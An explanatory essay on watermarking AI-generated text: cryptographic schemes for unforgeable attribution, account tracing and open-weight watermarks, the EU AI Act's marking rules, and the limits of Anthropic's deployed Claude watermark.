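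Christ and Gunn's 2024 paper combines a fragile test with a robust one by adding "unforgeable public attribution" to the pseudorandom-code watermark. A public algorithm identifies which part of a text the model produced, and no efficient user can make it identify text that the model did not produce. The operator also keeps the robust secret-key detector. For the altered drug paragraph, the secret-key detector would still report a watermark, but the public algorithm would not attribute the changed passage to the model. This division is sensible because whether a text derives from the model is a different question from whether the model wrote its exact words. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) similarly mixes two complementary signals into every token, because making a single signal better at attributing edited text makes it easier to spoof.

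### Recovering the original wording

Whether the altered paragraph "comes from" the model depends partly on how we define the phrase. Song and Shahabi propose settling the definition first, by imagining a complete log of the model's prompts and responses and an explicit rule for which texts count as derived from them. A false positive is then any text that the detector flags but that doesn't count as derived under the rule, whether or not its writer had seen marked outputs.

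They later worked with Huijia Lin to build a watermark that applies this idea to lightly edited text. It is unforgeable, meaning that an efficient attacker can produce text that the detector flags only if that text is close to a response the attacker received. It is also recoverable, meaning that the detector can return the original wording.

The generator divides its response into blocks, and each block carries a signature of the previous one. An ordinary signature would fail after a single changed bit, so Lin and colleagues sign a special kind of hash instead. The verifier can compare two such hashes to check whether their blocks differ in only a small fraction of bits. Given the signed hash and the edited block, it can also find exactly which bits changed and reverse them. The altered drug paragraph still passes the test, but the verifier recovers the original sentence, with "lowers" in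 it, unless the change is in the final block. An instructor could use the same method to see what a student copied from a model before editing it.

This seems the most useful answer to piggyback spoofing, since no fixed limit on edits can separate harmless changes from harmful ones. But the signature's length is a constant fraction of the block it signs, so the next block needs enough entropy to carry it. The scheme handles only substitutions because the blocks must stay aligned, and one inserted word can disrupt everything after it. The unforgeability guarantee does not cover the final block, which has no later block to carry its signature. A secret-key version tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits, but the fraction tolerated by the publicly checkable version shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows.

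The "ideal" pseudorandom codes of 2024 do not by themselves make watermarks in ordinary text unforgeable. They guarantee that a string far from every codeword will not be flagged, but predictable text is only a very noisy copy of its codeword. A text can therefore be far from everything the model wrote and still be close enough to a codeword to be flagged.

### Tracing text to an account

Even a perfect signature identifies only the model operator's key, not the user who requested the text. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a bot that uses ChatGPT for romance scams. If one messaging platform detects the watermark and bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. A watermark that identified the scammer's ChatGPT account would let the model's operator cut off access and might give the victims someone to sue.

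Giving every user a separate key would make detection too slow, because the detector would have to try them all. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. But an account number for that many people needs only 28 bits, and Cohen and colleagues spread those bits over the text. They create two keys for each position in the number, one for a 0 and one for a 1, or 56 in all. For each block of text, the generator picks a random position in the account number and marks the block with the key for the bit at that position. The detector tries all 56 keys, and each match reveals one bit of the number.

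One block is enough to show that the text came from the model. Tracing it to an account needs at least one block for every position in the account number, and the positions come up at random, so some will repeat before others appear. The blocks may come from different responses and appear in any order. For an account number of L bits, L · (ln L + λ) blocks are enough, except with probability e^−λ. With 28 bits and a failure rate of one in a million, that is about 480 blocks, or 48,000 tokens if each block took 100 tokens. A scam bot could write that much in a few weeks, but a student essay would be far too short.

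The construction relies on undetectability because users who could tell which position a block encoded could publish only blocks that revealed the same few bits. Without undetectability, the proof works only if the published text contains nearly everything the user ever received from the model. The 2023 scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir can serve as the underlying watermark, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it remains detectable when users adapt their prompts to earlier answers. With that scheme, the blocks must survive unchanged.

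Several users might also mix text from their accounts so that the extracted bits match none of them. Cohen and colleagues prevent this with fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised for problems such as leaked films. For a film, the distributor gives each reviewer a copy with a different pattern of tiny variations. Reviewers who splice their copies together can choose between variations only in scenes where their copies differ. The code is designed so that the spliced pattern still identifies at least one of them and nobody innocent, provided the group is no larger than a limit set in advance. The number of blocks required grows roughly as c² · (log c)² for c colluders, so doubling the group more than quadruples the text needed. The codes with the best theoretical growth rates also have very large constant factors.

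This protection against false accusation assumes that colluders see only outputs from their own accounts. If someone copies enough marked text that another user has published, the trace will lead to that user, so piggyback spoofing can frame a person as well as a company.

Tracing also weakens every user's privacy, because the generator has to mark each reply before anyone knows whether it will be misused. Whoever holds the tracing key could identify the author of an anonymous political post or a whistleblower's letter. One short post would usually contain too few blocks to trace, but an investigator could combine everything published under the same pseudonym. Even without the list of account holders, someone with the detection keys could tell that two long texts came from the same account.

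### Watermarks in published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can sample tokens with ordinary software, which removes all the watermarks described so far with no loss of quality. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) therefore put the watermark in the weights.

A model's last layer computes a score for each token, and part of that score is a constant called a bias. Christ and colleagues add to each token's bias a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. These numbers are the secret key. Adding 0.5 to a token's bias multiplies its probability by about 1.65, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The detector adds up the secret numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and should grow with the number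 of distinct tokens for marked text, provided the text has enough entropy. The scheme gives up undetectability because it makes some tokens permanently more likely, much as a green list does.

No proof can cover an attacker who can train a good model from scratch, so Christ and colleagues assume that the attacker is uncertain about the original biases. Given the published biases, the attacker's best guess at the originals is a normal distribution centred on the published values, with standard deviation ε. The attacker therefore does not know which biases the watermark raised and which it lowered. In a space with one dimension per token, a move in a blindly chosen direction hardly ever goes far towards the original. To remove the watermark, the attacker has to make a change about √n/√(log n) times as large as the one that added it, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 50,000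 tokens this factor is roughly 60, ignoring constants. The proof measures loss of quality by the distance from the original biases, so such a large change counts as ruining the model.

The assumption fails if the attacker knows the original biases, for example because the developer has also released an unmarked version. It would also fail for architectures that normally have no biases in the last layer, because an attacker could set them all to zero. For detection from text, the proof covers only attackers who change these biases and nothing else. Christ and colleagues argue informally that someone who succeeded by changing other weights could use the resulting model to learn how to change the biases, but they leave a proof to future work.

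They tested the scheme on two of Meta's open models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, the detector caught at least 80% of marked responses when ε was 0.5 or more, with false-alarm rates set at 1% and 5%. Both false-alarm rates are far too high for a scheme meant to avoid false accusations. The proof also guarantees little at this length. With ε = 0.3, its bound on missed detections becomes useful only above about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

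Christ and colleagues simulated removing the watermark by adding more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B. Another language model, Mistral-7B Instruct, graded the output out of 100, and unmarked text averaged 59.9.

| Attacker's noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Same size as the watermark's | Detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more |
| Twice as large | At ε = 1, quality fell to 0 and detection was still at least 50% |
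| Five times as large | Quality was close to 0 for ε of 0.6 or more |

Detection fell partly because the damaged models produced repetitive text, which left too few distinct tokens to test. The watermark thus held up well against an attacker who changes the biases blindly, the kind of attacker described in the proof.

Fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further on new text, is a more realistic threat because the text guides the changes. If the watermark makes a word too common, human text contains it less often than the model predicts, so training lowers the word's bias. With enough good text, this should move the biases of common words back towards their original values. The experiments did not include fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues had earlier found that it destroyed a different kind of watermark in the weights, which a model had learned by training on marked text.

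## What labelling laws ask for and what deployed text watermarks deliver

In 2023, Christ and colleagues cited US government pressure as one reason to watermark text. Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models in 2026, but did so to comply with European law.

Christ and 13 co-authors support watermarking in their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), but say that it is "not a silver bullet". They found the labelling laws and bills of the time vague, and want legislators to consider what current schemes can do and how they differ. They also argue that identifying AI text in general would require every company that offers a model to adopt a common standard. Without one, each company can recognise only its own output.

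The survey predates the details of the European rules, and Christ does not appear to have commented publicly on them.

### What the law requires of text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as artificial. The European Commission says the marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable as far as technically feasible", allowing for cost, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content. The duty began on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

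Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that turns this standard into specific measures. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply, while the others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

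The Code generally requires at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields. Text under 200 tokens needs no mark.

That threshold is low by the standards of Christ's proofs. Ordinary prose has roughly one bit of entropy per token. At that rate, the 2023 scheme with a 128-bit seed would leave the first 128 tokens unmarked while it gathered the seed. In a 200-token text, the remaining 72 tokens would raise the detector's score by only about 1.4 standard deviations, too little to justify accusing anyone. A company that wants to detect its watermark near the Code's minimum length needs a scheme that starts marking sooner.

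The Code also requires companies to show low error rates on varied samples, including content from other sources, and to repeat the measurements after modifications and attempts to hide the content's origin. PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), another law firm's account, mentions no maximum error rate. Until the EU's AI Office approves common benchmarks, companies may use their own. This testing standard is weaker than soundness, which limits the chance of a false alarm for every possible text. Zhao and colleagues consider it essential to cover every text, because a detector that is accurate only on certain kinds of writing may flag other kinds disproportionately. None of the four legal standards specifically addresses forgery.

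By 2 February 2027, companies must also make their detectors interoperable, so that someone checking a text does not have to try each company's tool in turn. This would go some way towards the common standard that the survey calls for. Freshfields lists the options:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use;
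- a shared detector run by a group of signatories;
- another solution that works comparably well.

A signpost looks hard to fit into text. It would need seven bits to distinguish the 95 organisations that have signed the Code's section on marking, and Zhao and colleagues note that practical text watermarks typically carry only a few bits.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and public tools to detect them, but leaves out text. Aaronson had hoped the state would solve a collective-action problem, since a company that watermarks alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. He writes that the legislators exempted text "for some reason". Whatever the reason, text is harder to watermark, because it usually contains much less randomness than images or sound.

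### Anthropic's watermark and its relatives

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, and credits Aaronson's 2022 proposal as the origin of this family of watermarks. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, Claude might write "overcast" or "grey". The secret key and the few preceding words determine which word it writes, as in Aaronson's scheme. SynthID chooses through a small tournament in which candidate words drawn from the model's distribution compete in pairs and scores derived from the key determine the winners.

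By early December 2026, the watermark covered 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. It applies worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

Christ's work on entropy would predict most of the limits that Anthropic states. Anthropic says the mark is weak in very short passages, factual statements and code, although comments in code leave some room for it. Heavy editing, paraphrase or translation may remove the mark. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text, and Anthropic calls even a positive one "not fully conclusive".

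Most outsiders cannot yet run the detector, which is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that need to check their own output. Universities can apply, but the listed groups do not include individual readers. In August, Aaronson had understood that anyone would be able to use it. Anthropic says it plans to expand access.

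The restriction is consistent with the Code, which, according to PLMJ, reserves less reliable tools for specialists and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. It also improves security, because someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep altering a text until it passed.

The disadvantage is that everyone else has to trust the company's result. Zhao and colleagues point out that with many schemes, a dishonest model owner could take human-written text and construct a fake key that makes it appear watermarked. For some schemes, the owner could rule this out by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the key in advance without revealing it. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts mentions such a commitment.

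Google already used SynthID in its Gemini text models and has published an implementation that others can use. But Aaronson reports that Google heavily restricts who can check for Gemini's watermark, which has made the scheme of little use to academics who suspect students of cheating. OpenAI once declined to deploy Aaronson's watermark but has signed the Code, and he wrote in August that the company had suggested it would follow Anthropic. Mistral has also signed the Code and uses a scheme from the same family.

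### How the deployed schemes compare with Christ's guarantees

Schemes in this family are not undetectable in Christ's sense. Zhao and colleagues call Aaronson's version "distortion-free", but that guarantee covers only one response at a time, and only as long as no short phrase repeats.

A user could notice the mark by asking for the next word of the weather sentence a thousand times. An unmarked model might write "overcast" 600 times and "grey" 400 times, while the marked one would be biased toward the same word each time. Designers can reduce the problem by leaving repeated phrases unmarked, but Anthropic does not say in its post whether Claude does so. The company calls its pattern undetectable "to the reader", which is a weaker claim than Christ's.

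Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms, which Christ and colleagues consider completely unacceptable, and does not state how long a text must be for reliable detection. The operator can set a strict limit on false alarms, because the design lets it calculate their rate for any threshold. A university that checks 50,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag about 50 of them at a rate of one false alarm per thousand, roughly the best that Zhao and colleagues report for detectors without watermarks. At one per million, it would wrongly flag about one essay every 20 years.

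The deployed schemes survive light edits better than the 2023 scheme, which needs a long unchanged passage. If the generator looks only at the four preceding words, a word contributes to detection only when it and those four are unchanged. Replacing one word in ten at random leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the signal, so detection needs nearly three times as much text. Replacing one word in four leaves 24%, so detection needs about 18 times as much.

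Companies have thus given up full undetectability for a watermark that starts early and tolerates some editing. Pseudorandom codes would provide both undetectability and robustness, but at the time of the survey nobody had built them into a practical watermark for language models.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its watermark is unforgeable. It warns that people may modify marked text or combine it with other material, which is all that piggyback spoofing requires.

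### Whether the mark alters the prose

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, attacked Anthropic's watermark as an adulteration of the text. He seems to have assumed that the watermark pushes the model away from the best word. Aaronson replied that there was no original text to adulterate, since before the random draw that picks each word, it was "only ever a cloud of probabilities". Readers of Aaronson's post added that a model that always chose its most probable word would need no random draw, but that people generally consider the results worse. One reader attributed the confusion to green-list watermarks, which do change the probabilities. In a later post, Gruber accepted that a watermark might leave quality intact, but thought it highly unlikely and asked for examples.

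Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

Aaronson's argument is convincing for a single answer, and these results support it, but they provide less evidence about variety across many answers. Zhao and colleagues imagine an image generator whose watermark makes it produce excellent pictures of dogs and nothing else. Anyone who rated the pictures one at a time would find nothing wrong. Similarly, a copywriter who asks Claude for 20 endings to the same sentence might get less variety than from an unmarked model. The effect may be too small to matter in practice,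 but only a guarantee that covers many responses, such as undetectability, rules it out.

### Who gets caught

Aaronson thinks the main technical drawback of these schemes is that the watermark is easy to remove, and a commenter under his post objects that they therefore don't stop real criminals. Anthropic concedes that replacing every word removes the mark, but adds that such a text is arguably no longer AI-generated. That argument is reasonable if a person rewrites the text, but not if they paste it into a paraphrasing tool.

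The usual defence is that catching careless users is still worthwhile. Aaronson cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects watermarks to do more good than harm despite this weakness. Zhao and colleagues argue that most users will probably never try to remove a mark, especially when they lose nothing if someone finds it. Their example is a developer who wants to leave AI-generated images out of a training set. The argument is weaker for student essays, because a student who knows about the detector has a good reason to evade it. A watermark would mainly catch students who don't know how to remove it or don't bother. That may still be many students, but the most deliberate cheats would be the most likely to escape.

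Some of Aaronson's readers also worry that companies will eventually put user identities in the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, but outsiders cannot easily check this from the text. Better cryptography would make checking harder. Zhao and colleagues note that an undetectable watermark could carry tracking information that users provably could not notice.

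### Written by AI, or only edited by it

European law partly answers the question Christ and colleagues raised in their slides about corrected grammar and emails made more formal. Article 50(2), which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reprints in Italian, exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Such corrections would rarely carry a detectable watermark anyway.

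The formal email is a harder case because it may well carry a detectable mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the similar case of press officers who write a release themselves, then use Claude to clean it up or translate it. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

The strength of a watermark depends on how many free choices of wording the model made, which is a poor guide to who supplied the ideas or did the work. An essay that a person researched and wrote, and Claude only translated, can therefore carry a stronger mark than a program Claude wrote from scratch. Anthropic says a watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

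The separate rules on visible labels require publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A reviewed article may therefore need no label and still test positive for a watermark. The first draft of the Code required publishers to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped that classification but offers optional icons for the two cases.
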